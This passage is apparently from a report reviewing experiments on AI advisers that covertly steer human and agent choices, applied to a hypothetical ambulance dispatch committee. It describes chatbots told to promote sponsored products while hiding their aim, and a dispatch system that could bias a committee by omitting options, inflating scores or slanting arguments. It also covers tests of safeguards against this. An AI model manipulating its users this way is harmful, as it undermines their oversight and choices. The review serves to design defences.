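The experiments on charts and decoys had no adviser. A dispatch system that talks to the committee can also argue for A, answer objections and adapt its case to each member. Researchers have measured the effect of this kind of persuasion, usually by telling a chatbot to promote one option and recording what people choose.

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial. Participants talked to a shopping assistant built on GPT-4 that subtly favoured one of two products, then made a hypothetical choice between them. About 36% would have chosen differently if the assistant had favoured the other product. Later trials used more realistic tasks and tested some safeguards.

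### Placement and persuasion

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, separated the effect of an option's position from the effect of what the adviser says about it. They asked 2,012 regular US e-book readers to pick a book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored". Some people used an ordinary search page, with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The rest talked to a chatbot, which ran on one of five leading models and showed five books per search, with the sponsored one first.

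The chatbot came in four versions. One described every book neutrally, using the catalogue's text. Another tried to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. A third did the same, but participants read a warning that it would promote some products and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books. The fourth had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
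|---|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books on top | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored book first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion, labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Top placement on the search page had no clear effect, and first place in the chat had a small one. Persuasion had a much larger effect, and the five models did not differ significantly.

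These figures give rough steering ranges if we assume that each person chose from a single set of five books. With neutral descriptions, the book listed first had a 26.8% chance of being chosen and the others averaged 18.3% each, so a system that controlled only the order could change a book's chance by about 8.5 points. With persuasion, the promoted book had a 61.2% chance and the others averaged 9.7% each, a difference of 51.5 points. The promoted book was also listed first, so its position may account for some of that difference. If the two effects add, randomizing the order would remove about a sixth of it.

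Random ordering therefore stops the dispatch system from steering the committee through the order of the options, but order is the smaller source of influence. The system could still persuade the committee to choose A, whatever order the clerk draws.

The chatbots persuaded people partly by neglecting the other books. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average, and the models often attached warnings to the alternatives or described them in a flat phrase. These two habits predicted a sponsored choice better than anything the models did to praise the sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the models chose their own tactics in each conversation. But it is a reason to check how the dispatch system describes B and C as well as A, and to require descriptions of similar length in a fixed format.

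When the chatbot had to hide its persuasion, the steering range fell from 51.5 points to about 26 on the same rough calculation. The prospect of having its conversations checked might limit a system's steering in a similar way, but the system would still have three times as much influence as one that controlled only the order of the options.

### When every option is on the screen

The readers in Salvi and colleagues' study never saw the whole catalogue, so the chatbot also had some control over which books they considered. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) removed this control by having participants choose between two providers of the same index fund and showing them the exact fees of both.

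Participants first decided how much to invest in each of six periods, up to 100 units, and then picked a provider. Provider A took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value, while Provider B took 6 units and 3%. For someone investing 50 units at a time, A is better, because (50 − 2) × 0.91 is 43.7 and (50 − 6) × 0.97 is 42.7. For someone investing 100 units at a time, B is better, by 91.2 to 89.2. The better provider stays better whatever the market does, so the other is dominated.

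A chatbot running on GPT-5 mini then promoted one of the two providers, picked at random. In other groups, a human adviser did this and earned a £2.50 bonus if the investor chose the promoted provider.

| Adviser | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better provider when the adviser promoted the other | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, no interest disclosed | 87.2% | 34.4% | 52.8 points |
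| Bank's chatbot, interest disclosed | 90.0% | 35.2% | 54.8 points |
| Lay person, interest disclosed | 80.1% | 48.8% | 31.3 points |
| Financial adviser, interest disclosed | 82.2% | 38.4% | 43.8 points |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better provider. The chatbot could therefore help people a great deal or harm them about as much, depending on its instructions. It clearly outperformed lay advisers, but its lead over the professionals is less certain because only 200 investors had a professional adviser. Investors most often sent just one message, so long conversations don't explain the chatbot's success.

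The chatbot had this influence even though the list of options was complete and short, and investors could have found the better provider with a calculator. Similarly, disclosing the whole front would stop the dispatch system from hiding C, but the system could still give the committee a misleading explanation of the figures.

Greubel and colleagues also found that biased advice misled investors who did well on their own. Among people who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose the better provider, B, without advice, but only 48.4% did so when the neutral chatbot promoted A. The researchers suggest that financial literacy may not be enough protection. However, those investors may not have understood the fees. For people who invested less, A was better, but only 28.1% chose it without advice. Most people in both groups therefore picked B, perhaps because its percentage fee looked low. If so,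 the chatbot may have changed the minds of more people who were following a rule of thumb than people who had compared the fees carefully.

Another trial shows a similar effect with four options. It used the adviser mentioned earlier that earned 100 points if the user ended up preferring a hidden target. All 233 participants saw the options in random order and rated them before and after the conversation, so two of the five safeguards were roughly in place. In the current analysis, the odds of rating the target above the best option were about five times as high with this adviser as with a neutral one (odds ratios of 5.2 for purchases and 5.5 for emotional problems). If 20% of people rated the target higher after talking to the neutral adviser, an odds ratio of 5.2 would mean that about 57% did so with the adviser that had a hidden target, which is a little under three times as many.

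Giving the adviser a list of established psychological tactics made no clear difference, so a hidden goal seems to be enough to steer people. But the scenarios were hypothetical, and the neutral adviser was trying to help people, so its good advice may explain some of the gap between the groups.

### Disclosing an interest

Disclosing that an adviser has an interest in a particular result is different from disclosing the options the committee could choose. Companies and regulators often rely on disclosing interests, which has a poor record in these trials.

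In the book trial, labels and a warning reduced sponsored choices by 5.7 points, from 61.2% to 55.5%. The drop was not statistically significant, but the labels may still have helped. The 95% interval, calculated from the published standard errors, runs from a 1-point rise to a 12-point fall. Persuasion had added 34 points to the effect of placement, so the labels probably removed a sixth of that and at most about a third. The comparison is slightly weaker than a normal randomized one because Salvi and colleagues recruited the group with labels in a second study, about two weeks after the first.

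In the fund trial, disclosure had no detectable effect. Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that another participant, playing the bank, would receive a bonus depending on their choice, but they did not know which choice would trigger it. The disclosure was of little use to them because the chatbot promoted the better provider about half the time, so ignoring it would have cost them as much as it saved. A committee told only that "the supplier may have an interest in the outcome" is in the same position.

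A more specific disclosure worked better. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without disclosure, and by 13.1 points with a prominent label identifying the content as AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so few learned anything from the label. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also read the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method, and the order to hide its purpose.

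It is unclear why this disclosure halved the effect while the sponsor labels did so little, since both revealed what the chatbot was promoting. Reading an order to conceal may make people more suspicious than a familiar advertising label does, or disclosure may affect policy opinions differently from choices between books. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested disclosure of the intent, method and concealment together, so their trial cannot show which part mattered.

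Warnings can also change people's opinion of an adviser without changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports this among 2,610 people who talked to a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified.

Disclosure may work less well against an adviser that can respond to it. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) describes an experiment by Cain and colleagues in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar, with help from human advisers who earned more when the estimates were high. The advisers exaggerated far more when this incentive was disclosed. The estimators allowed for some exaggeration but not enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

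The chatbots in the book trial did not try harder to persuade people when the labels were shown, although they sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot could not adapt because it had no information about which disclosure people had seen. A system trained on thousands of conversations with people who had read its instructions might recover some of the lost 6 points.

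The useful disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, but the dispatch system may favour A because of its training, without any instruction to do so. The ambulance service then has no instructions to quote and may not know that there is anything to disclose.

### Noticing and resisting

Few people in the book trial realised that the chatbot was steering them. Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias and, if so, which products the chatbot had favoured. Only 22.3% reported bias when the chatbot persuaded openly, and 14.6% when it concealed its aim. Those who noticed bias were usually right about which books the chatbot favoured. The detection score in the table is the share of the named products that were sponsored, with a zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Even with labels on the screen, the score reached only 35.1%, although some people may not have regarded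 a labelled promotion as bias.

Noticing the steering doesn't protect people much. In Werner and colleagues' experiment, 61% noticed that the assistant was steering them, but the steering still had a significant effect on their choices. Distrust may not help either. Zac and Gal gave 265 people a budget of 15 euros to buy an item of clothing on Amazon, and let them keep what they didn't spend. People who used chatbots trusted the help less than people who used ordinary search, but they spent more. Spending rose most, by over a euro on average, with a chatbot instructed to promote expensive products. The clothes chatbot users bought had no better customer ratings.

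Disclosing the sponsorship afterwards changed few decisions. Salvi and colleagues offered participants a choice between their book and a $1 bonus, and 30% to 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In the persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had produced real conviction. But participants could only exchange the book for a dollar. They could not choose another book, whereas a committee that learned the dispatch system had been promoting A would want to choose another option.

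Warnings during the conversation look more promising. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (*AI Watchdog*, 2026) built a separate program that monitors a conversation and alerts the user when the chatbot appears to use a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or favouring a brand. They tested it on 150 people who were planning a trip and researching a presentation. People followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations without the program and 53.7% with live warnings. Briefing people about the tactics beforehand did not significantly reduce the rate. Live warnings that required a written response did not significantly reduce it either, with people following 63.0% of the recommendations.

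With only about 30 people in each group, the trial can't establish which kind of warning is best, and the difference between the two kinds of live warning could easily be chance. Eighty percent of participants never flagged a manipulative message themselves, so the warnings seem to have helped people resist the tactics without making them better at spotting them. For the ambulance service, this supports having a second system comment on the first, as long as the second doesn't share the first one's goal.

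The most direct test for a Pareto front would compare a persuasive adviser alone with the same adviser beside a complete table of options, but none of these trials does this. The nearest result is from *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026), which tested language models rather than people. The models' instructions hinted that they should recommend a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative. Asking first for a neutral comparison table reduced the rate of sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0% across ten open models.

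This precaution is easy and worth taking, but it may work less well for the dispatch policies. A table makes it obvious that a flight is overpriced, but policy A really does save the most lives. The test also measured what the models recommended, not what people chose, and the fund trial shows that people can follow bad advice even when they have all the relevant figures.

### From shoppers to committees

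Like the lottery experiments, shopping trials involve low stakes and quick choices, so they may exaggerate how easily an adviser could steer a committee. Most participants in the book trial cared so little about their choice that they preferred a dollar to the book, so they had no reason to resist a confident recommendation. They finished the study in about 11 minutes. An ambulance committee can also consult its own staff and ask a rival supplier what is wrong with A.

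The trials may also understate the effect for other reasons. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so the chatbots often had to promote something that didn't suit the reader. A dispatch system can make a better case for the policy it favours, because every policy on the front is the right choice for someone. Greubel and colleagues propose screening out recommendations of dominated products, which would remove the bad advice in their trial but not a recommendation of A, which isn't dominated. A committee member who suspects the system of bias also can't prove it wrong with a calculation, as an investor could. The committee may depend on the system to explain how it estimated the waits, and may use it every year, while the trials covered a single session.

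Voting could either magnify or reduce the effect of steering. Suppose nine members vote independently between A and B, and the system can raise each member's chance of choosing A from 40% to 60%. The chance of a majority for A then rises from 27% to 73%, so a 20-point shift for each member becomes a 47-point shift for the committee. If the system can instead raise each member's chance from 10% to 30%, the chance of a majority rises only from almost zero to 10%. Steering is therefore most dangerous when the committee is closely divided, which is likely when the options are all defensible. Discussion among the members could shift these figures in either direction.

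The trial on policy opinions is closer to a committee's work than the shopping trials are, but it measured the opinions of individuals on issues that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose because people were easy to persuade on them. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) propose testing a system for manipulation in the specific setting where people will use it, and they ran studies with 10,101 participants across public policy, finance and health. For the ambulance service, that would mean testing the adviser on groups that have to agree on a dispatch policy and defend it.

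## Software tests of a separate presenting system

The advisers in those trials had a goal and also wrote the text people read. Using a separate presenter with no stake in A splits these roles. Researchers have tested arrangements like this mainly in software, with simulated choosers or none.

### What separation removes

If the presenter receives only the policies and their scores, and its display doesn't otherwise depend on which policy the dispatch system favours, the dispatch system can influence the display only through those inputs. In the invented figures used earlier, its control over order, defaults and the decoy A2 gave it a steering range of 35 percentage points. If the presenter always sorts by lives saved and sets no default, the dispatch system can still add A2, which raises the chance of A being chosen from 28% to 35%, so its range falls to 7 points. Sorting by lives saved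 may well help A, but the dispatch system didn't choose that order.

The dispatch system still decides which policies reach the presenter, so it can leave out C as well as add A2. It may also supply the scores. If it reports that A saves 64 lives when the correct figure is 60, a presenter that charts its inputs accurately will still show the false number. The dispatch system can also steer through any text it supplies. If the presenter copies the titles "Rapid Rescue Plan" for A and "Reduced Coverage Plan" for B, it passes the steering on to the committee.

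*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) suggests rewriting such text in neutral language as a safeguard, which the presenter could do. But rewriting doesn't restore facts that the original left out. In the same paper, language models acting as judges were generally good at spotting biased answers to factual questions, but failed when they couldn't see the source material. The presenter therefore needs the simulation records if it is meant to catch slanted claims.

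The presenting system should probably not read the dispatch system's reasoning. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, gave language models multiple-choice questions with a misleading cue, such as a statement that most people had chosen a particular answer. The model Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5% of these questions correctly on its own, but only 40.0% after reading the reasoning and answer of another model, Qwen2.5-72B. Simple copying can't explain the drop, because Qwen alone was right 83.0% of the time. GPT-4o, by contrast, improved from 81.0% to 88.7% after reading Qwen's reasoning. A model that resists bias on its own may therefore do badly when it reads another model's reasoning, so the ambulance service would have to test a presenter in the role it will play.

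Separation can also withhold useful information. The dispatch system may have information that A's estimate depends on a bridge reopening, but a presenter that receives only the scores can't warn anyone. The service can reduce this loss by requiring the same information about every policy, including its main assumptions and the uncertainty in each score. The presenter could also have a target of its own and become a new source of steering.

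### Two systems from the same model family

If one company trained both systems, the presenter may share the goal it is meant to keep out of the display. Buying from two suppliers doesn't rule this out, because both products may run on the same underlying model.

Models from the same family also tend to favour each other's writing. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had models from four families compare pairs of answers. Support for the same answers was 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points higher among judges from the family that wrote them than among judges from other families, even though no judge assessed its own output. Text from their own family was more predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this reduced the effect by 61%. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked answers to medical questions from eight models. On average, a judge placed its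 own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) found no significant family preference in any of three families after removing differences in quality.

This favouritism matters most if the presenter edits or selects text that the dispatch system wrote. A presenter that receives only numbers has no familiar prose to favour, but it may still share the dispatch system's blind spots and fail to mention a risk that system overlooked.

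Choosing a presenting system from another developer gives only limited protection against shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture, but also when they are individually more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that models' mistakes become more similar as they become more capable.

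A second model's ability may matter as much as its being different from the first. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and documentation written by one model. Two fresh reviews by that same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by a model from another developer found 56.7%. But this mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability.

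Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. When a cue claimed expert support for an answer, a small Qwen model followed by a large one reached 74.0% accuracy. A large Qwen model followed by GPT-4o reached 82.8%, but replacing GPT-4o with each of the other four non-Qwen models gave only 50.0% to 71.5%. The comparison is imperfect because the same-family pair started from a weaker model, but the results don't support the idea that any model from another family would work as the second model.

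### A design that separates search, scoring and display

The fullest test of separation so far comes from de la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, who work at the bank Grupo Santander. In February 2026 they published a design for financial decisions in which the options are AI tools for jobs such as detecting fraud. It works as follows:

1. A fixed program generates the candidates. It has no goal and doesn't learn, and it deliberately produces more candidates than necessary. The AI agent therefore can't keep a rival off the initial list.
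2. The agent scores each candidate for usefulness, risk and stability, and writes arguments for and against it. It can't add or remove candidates.
3. A second fixed program, the reducer, applies hard rules and limits the spread of the scores. It keeps the Pareto front, restricts how many similar candidates survive, and drops any that score below 0.3 on any measure. A weighted lottery, with random numbers committed before the scoring, then decides which candidates go forward.
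4. A presentation gate checks the result. Every option needs at least one argument for it and one against, along with required disclosures such as its risks. The gate also checks claims against source data and puts the options in random order. If something is missing, it blocks the output.

A separate circuit breaker slows or stops the system after repeated problems, until a person has reviewed them.

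The lottery makes more sense for a long list than for the ambulance service's four policies, where it could remove C for no good reason. The two-sided arguments suit the dispatch decision better. Miller (2023) argues in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that recommendations make people fixate on one answer, and that explanations often fail to correct this because people pay little attention to them. He proposes that decision tools give evidence for and against each option and make no recommendation. He intends this for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore.

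Requiring an argument on each side doesn't make the sides equal. The agent could write five strong points in favour of A and only a minor one against it, such as that some staff will need new maps. In this design, the agent with the goal still writes the arguments and the gate only checks them, so the gate is more like an editor than a separate presenter. The tests therefore provide little evidence about a presenter that writes its own descriptions.

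### What the tests found

De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz tried five ways to bias the display on each of 15 tasks, for 75 runs per configuration. They then repeated the tests with individual safeguards switched off or altered.

| Configuration | Successful attempts out of 75 | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All safeguards on | 34 | 45.3% |
| Presentation gate off | 36 | 48.0% |
| Circuit breaker off | 36 | 48.0% |
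| No limit on the spread of scores | 37 | 49.3% |
| No restriction on similar candidates | 43 | 57.3% |

Two more attempts succeeded with the gate off. This difference could be chance, because if we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval for the gate's effect extends from a 19-point reduction in the success rate to a 13-point increase. The larger, 12-point difference in the last row could also be chance.

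The differences between types of attempt were much larger. Averaged over the configurations, attempts to influence the order never succeeded, one-sided arguments succeeded 30% of the time, and inflated scores succeeded 83% of the time. Attempts aimed at the lottery succeeded in 34% of runs, and attempts to exploit the minimum scores in 75%.

Inflating the scores worked in every run where the design displayed anything. The remaining 17% of those runs were all blocked by two deliberately strict configurations, which blocked every run. A Pareto filter does little to prevent this, because raising a candidate's scores makes it harder for others to dominate it. This gives the ambulance service a strong reason to score the policies in its own simulator before they reach the presenter.

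Attempts to manipulate the order of the options failed, but they also failed with the gate off, so the gate may not be the reason. The agent may never have had any control over the order, because the reducer sets it independently.

One-sided arguments succeeded in 34% of runs on fraud detection, 56% on payment monitoring and none on quarterly business reviews. These figures combine runs with and without the gate, so they don't show how many one-sided arguments the gate stopped. Each configuration had 15 such attempts, so even if both of the extra successes with the gate off were one-sided arguments, the gate would have stopped only two.

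### How the authors measured success

No people made choices in these tests. An attempt was defined as successful if it biased the displayed options without triggering a block. The 45.3% figure is not a steering range, because a biased display might change anywhere from nobody's choice to most people's.

The tests also measured how heavily the design concentrated on one candidate. The index used is the probability that the most favoured candidate appears in the final list, minus one divided by the length of the list. With all safeguards on, it averaged 0.81, so some candidate appeared in at least 81% of runs. The paper accepts this concentration because the aim was to stop the agent from guaranteeing an outcome. But the index is a poor guide for a Pareto front, because a display that always shows all four dispatch policies scores 1 − ¼, or 0.75, although it omits nothing.

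Framing entropy measures how varied the arguments are. It hardly changed when the gate was turned off (1.62 with the gate, 1.64 without), and varied arguments can still be one-sided. Governance debt is the share of runs that ended in a block or without a proposal. It rose from one run in 90 to four in 90 with the gate off, although the authors write that removing the gate reduced such interventions. These counts are too small to show reliably whether governance debt rose or fell.

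The software scored perfectly on the last measure in every configuration. Whenever it detected a drop in quality, it issued a warning or blocked the output. This is useful, but the measure excludes any drops the software did not detect.

Separation may also weaken as a system learns. *Selection as Power* (2026), a follow-up by the same authors, rewarded the system for correct selections over 250 rounds and tested limits on how far it could come to favour one candidate. Without limits, the top candidate's selection probability reached 100% in one scenario and 98.5% in another. With limits, it still reached 94.2% and 95.0%, and in a third scenario the limits made no difference. The paper emphasises that the limits prevented complete dominance, but a committee would hardly notice the difference between 95% and 98.5%. Some concentration is reasonable when one candidate is better, and these tests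 used artificial rewards and a perfect evaluator. In the ambulance service, a presenter trained on which displays win approval could learn to promote whatever the dispatch system produces.

Evidence from human participants is more encouraging about adding a second layer. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that pointed out an adviser's manipulative tactics during the conversation. Participants' beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the adviser's goal on a 100-point scale with the interface, compared with 15.3 points without it. The interface only labelled the adviser's messages, though, whereas a separate presenter would replace them.

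### When the person requests each option

Ceyhan's ParetoChat lets users control which options appear next by requesting them in ordinary language. A separate presenter agent reports each option's scores and explains how the system interpreted the request.

Ceyhan measured how much effort this took and how good the final choices were. A simulated chooser, itself a language model, learned its preferences by receiving a value for each option it viewed. With ParetoChat, it viewed five to seven options on average, compared with nine to 25 for two established interactive methods, but its final choice was often somewhat worse. When improvements had diminishing value, the final option with ParetoChat fell short of the best by 0.7% to 3.4% of the range between the worst and best on the front. The older methods fell short by at most 2.5% and did better on every type of problem.

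Longer searches helped. On one set of three-objective problems, asking the chooser to continue for at least 15 rounds reduced the average shortfall from 4.2% to 1.7% and increased the number of options it viewed from six to about 11.

These tests don't measure steering, because no part of ParetoChat had a target. They also don't show how well people would communicate with ParetoChat, because Gemini 2.5 Pro ran every agent, including the simulated chooser.

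The translation of a request can steer the result without containing an obvious error. Suppose a committee member asks for a "balanced" policy costing $10m. The model that translates the request has to set a weight for how many lives a minute of waiting is worth, and that weight determines whether the result is A, B or C. All three are possible readings of "balanced". Showing the member the settings helps if they understand that 0.3 means a minute counts for three-tenths of a life.

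A presenting system can answer even a precise request wrongly. In a test on historical courier data, a user asked ParetoChat to minimise delivery delay and got a solution with a total delay of 288 minutes. The user asked for the lowest achievable figure and got the same solution, then repeated the question and got 285 minutes. When the user named the correct method, the delay was still 285 minutes, but the new solution was dominated by the previous one, because it had more pickup delay and was otherwise no better. A biased dispatch system could likewise present C's 11 minutes as the shortest possible wait, and a committee that hadn't seen the Pareto front would have no reason to object.

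### An agent on the chooser's side

A committee could instead leave the display to the dispatch system and have its own agent read it. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in this position by having them shop in nine simulated online marketplaces. In each of 52 tasks, exactly one product met all the user's requirements and was best on every stated preference. The agents saw either a neutral marketplace or one that promoted other products through eight common practices, such as sponsored placement and revealing part of the price late. All the facts stayed true, and an agent could find them before buying.

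Across five model families, the agents bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the neutral marketplaces and 17.3% of the time in the others. The strongest of the five, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol at a low reasoning setting, fell from 91.0% to 53.8%. In the general store, sponsored placement alone reduced its success rate from 100% to 63.3%, and all eight practices together reduced it to 51.7%. More reasoning raised its success rate against all eight to 90.0%.

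That advantage disappeared in a larger catalogue of 2,112 products on 88 pages. With more reasoning, GPT-5.6-Sol found the best product 90.0% of the time when the display was neutral, but in none of 50 attempts when the display was not neutral. Every failed attempt stopped on the first page.

Promotion also changed how agents judged what they saw. When Li and colleagues moved one inferior product into a sponsored slot, the number of agents that opened its page rose from 45 to 60 out of 60, but the number that bought it rose from 0 to 48. A separate presenter is meant to prevent this kind of influence, which these agents didn't reliably resist on their users' behalf.

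Another weakness was that when a user's request named two preferences without ranking them, agents usually bought whichever inspected product was best on the first. They did so in 45 of 50 attempts with the preferences in one order and 41 of 50 with the order reversed. An agent told to look for "lives saved and short waits" might therefore lean towards A, and reversing the order might make it lean towards B. The committee should state how to handle the trade-off, or tell its agent not to settle it.

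Li and colleagues improved the results by having agents write down the user's requirements before browsing and giving them a tool to check their search and evidence before buying. These changes raised the success rate of GPT-5.6-Terra, a smaller OpenAI model, from 11.7% to 66.7% in the general store, and that of GPT-5.6-Sol from zero to 80.0% in the large catalogue. Written instructions to do the same things helped less, with success rates of 30.0% and 13.3% respectively. The changes were much less useful to a weaker model, Qwen3.5-27B, which succeeded in only 4.2% of attempts with them.

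Each shopping task had one correct answer, but policies A, B, C and D on the Pareto front are all defensible, so the committee's agent can't simply report that A is wrong. It can instead check that the scores match the simulator, point out that A2 resembles A, and search for policies missing from the list. It is also less likely to stop too early, because there are only a few policies. If the service requires the dispatch system to supply every policy and score in a plain data file, the agent can work from the file and ignore the display.

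## Ballots, browser menus and airline displays: evidence from use

Voters, phone owners and travel agents all choose from lists, and governments have sometimes changed how those lists are ordered or who orders them. These changes show how people respond when the choice is real. But most of the evidence covers thousands or millions of separate choices, while the ambulance committee makes one.

### Candidate order on ballots

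Until 1975, California put incumbents first on the ballot in most statewide elections. The state's supreme court struck this down, along with alphabetical order, and the legislature introduced a lottery. Before each election, officials draw the 26 letters at random to form a new alphabet, then list the candidates by surname in that order. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) uses these draws to measure the effect of order. The draw is unrelated to candidates' popularity, so if candidates consistently do better when listed first, their position is the likely cause.

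For statewide offices, the drawn order applies only in the first of 80 districts, and the list rotates by one place in each district after that. The districts have roughly equal populations. Suppose there are five candidates and being listed first adds two percentage points to a candidate's vote share. With a single order, whoever won the draw would gain two points statewide. With rotation, each candidate comes first in 16 districts and gains about 0.4 points statewide. Rotation therefore shares the advantage almost equally, although voters in each district still respond to the order they see.

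Rotation also makes the effect harder to measure. Each election has only one random draw, and the districts are numbered from north to south, so a candidate may happen to be listed first in districts that already favor them. In the 2000 presidential election, George W. Bush's vote share was about nine points higher in districts where he was listed first than in those where he was listed last. An earlier study attributed this gap to ballot order, but Ho and Imai found almost the same pattern in Republican registration, which voters had chosen before they saw a ballot. When they compared first position with all other positions, Bush's advantage fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant.

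To reduce this problem, they combined results for 473 candidates in 80 races between 1978 and 2002.

| Candidates | Gain from first place, general elections | Gain from first place, primaries |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 0.05 points | 1.9 points |
| Republicans | −0.06 points | 2.2 points |
| Libertarians | 0.2 points | 6.6 points |
| Nonpartisan | 2.0 points | 3.4 points |

Ballot order matters more in primaries, where all the candidates have the same party label, than in general elections, where voters can learn a good deal from the label about a candidate they have never heard of. In 7 of 59 primaries, the runner-up's gain from being listed first may have been larger than the winner's margin, so putting the runner-up first on every ballot might have changed the result. In general elections, the estimated effects for Democrats and Republicans are close to zero, but their 95% intervals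 extend about one point in each direction, and an effect of that size could still decide a very close race.

Local elections are more like a single draw. In *Alphabet Soup*, Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard (2025) studied 29,076 nonpartisan local elections held in California between 1995 and 2021. The drawn alphabet sets the order on every ballot in these races, so the same candidate can benefit with all the voters. Candidates in first place averaged 33% of the vote and the others 22.9%. Most of this gap arises because crowded races pull down the average for the others much more. A ten-candidate race, for example, contributes one candidate in first place and nine others, all with small shares. After adjusting for the number of candidates, first place was worth 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

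It also raised a candidate's chance of winning by 4.7 to 5.8 percentage points, since a small gain in votes can decide a close race. This figure is more useful for the ambulance service than the gain in votes, because a committee chooses one option and the margin doesn't matter.

The advantage was largest for lesser-known offices such as treasurer, clerk and school board member, and small and statistically insignificant for mayors. It was 1.5 points in elections held alongside a presidential election, when ballots are long, and 1.1 points in those held separately from national elections, though this difference could be due to chance. Both patterns fit the theory that people rely on order when they know little about the options and have many decisions to make. The committee has only four policies to compare and a table of their scores, so order will probably affect it less than it affects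 a voter choosing a school board. Even in races where voters know little about the candidates, the advantage is well below the rough estimate of 8.5 points for first place in the AI book chats.

Among candidates who weren't already in office, being listed first was worth 1.9 points to non-white candidates and 1.2 to white ones. The lottery gives each candidate the same chance of being listed first, but some gain more from it than others. The same could be true of dispatch policies. If an unfamiliar policy gains more from being listed first than the current one does, a fair draw will still help it more on average than a fixed order that always puts it last.

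The committee can rotate the order of the policies, as on the statewide ballots, even though it decides only once. With eight members, the clerk can shuffle the list of four policies and then rotate it so that each policy comes first on two members' papers. This will help less if the members then discuss the policies in the order on the chair's copy.

### Microsoft's faulty shuffle

In December 2009, Microsoft settled a European antitrust case by agreeing to show Windows users a menu of browsers. It had first proposed listing them alphabetically by maker. Several rivals objected that this would put Apple's Safari first, IT World Canada reported. The final agreement required the five leading browsers to appear in random order each time the screen opened.

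The Slovak technology site DSL.sk tested Microsoft's browser choice screen in February 2010 and found that the order was far from random. Rob Weir of IBM then ran the screen's code 10,000 times in Internet Explorer and published the results (*Doing the Microsoft Shuffle*, 2010). A fair shuffle would put each browser in each position about 20% of the time.

| Browser | In first place | In last place |
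|---|---|---|
| Internet Explorer | 13% | 50% |
| Firefox | 21% | 12% |
| Opera | 21% | 25% |
| Chrome | 26% | 6% |
| Safari | 19% | 6% |

Microsoft's mistake was to use a sorting routine as a shuffle. A sorting routine compares pairs of items, and Microsoft's code made the result of each comparison random. But sorting routines rely on consistent results. If Opera belongs before Chrome and Chrome before Safari, the routine can place Opera before Safari without comparing them. When the results are random, an item's final position depends partly on where it started and which sorting method the computer uses. When Weir ran the same code in Firefox, Safari came last 53% of the time and Internet Explorer only 6%.

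The standard solution, the Fisher–Yates shuffle, dates from 1938. It picks one of the five browsers at random for one position, then one of the remaining four for the next, and so on until none are left. In Weir's test of this method, each browser appeared in each position 19% to 21% of the time. Microsoft replaced its code within about a week of his post. According to iTnews' *Microsoft amends code for browser ballot screen*, the company confirmed the change, and Weir said the new shuffle gave much better results.

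Weir thought the fault was a beginner's error, not a trick. The fault didn't obviously help Microsoft, since Internet Explorer users saw that browser in last place half the time. His test counted only the positions in which browsers appeared, so it can't show whether the fault affected what people installed.

The fault was easy to find because anyone could reload the page. Weir suggested doing so 20 times and counting how often Internet Explorer came last. With a fair shuffle, it would come last ten or more times in only about one test in 400. The ambulance committee can't test its shuffle this way because it sees only one order, which a fair shuffle is as likely to produce as any other. Unless the clerk uses slips of paper instead, somebody has to run the shuffle thousands of times before the meeting, on the same software that will make the real draw, since Microsoft's code behaved differently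 in different browsers.

### Browser menus on phones

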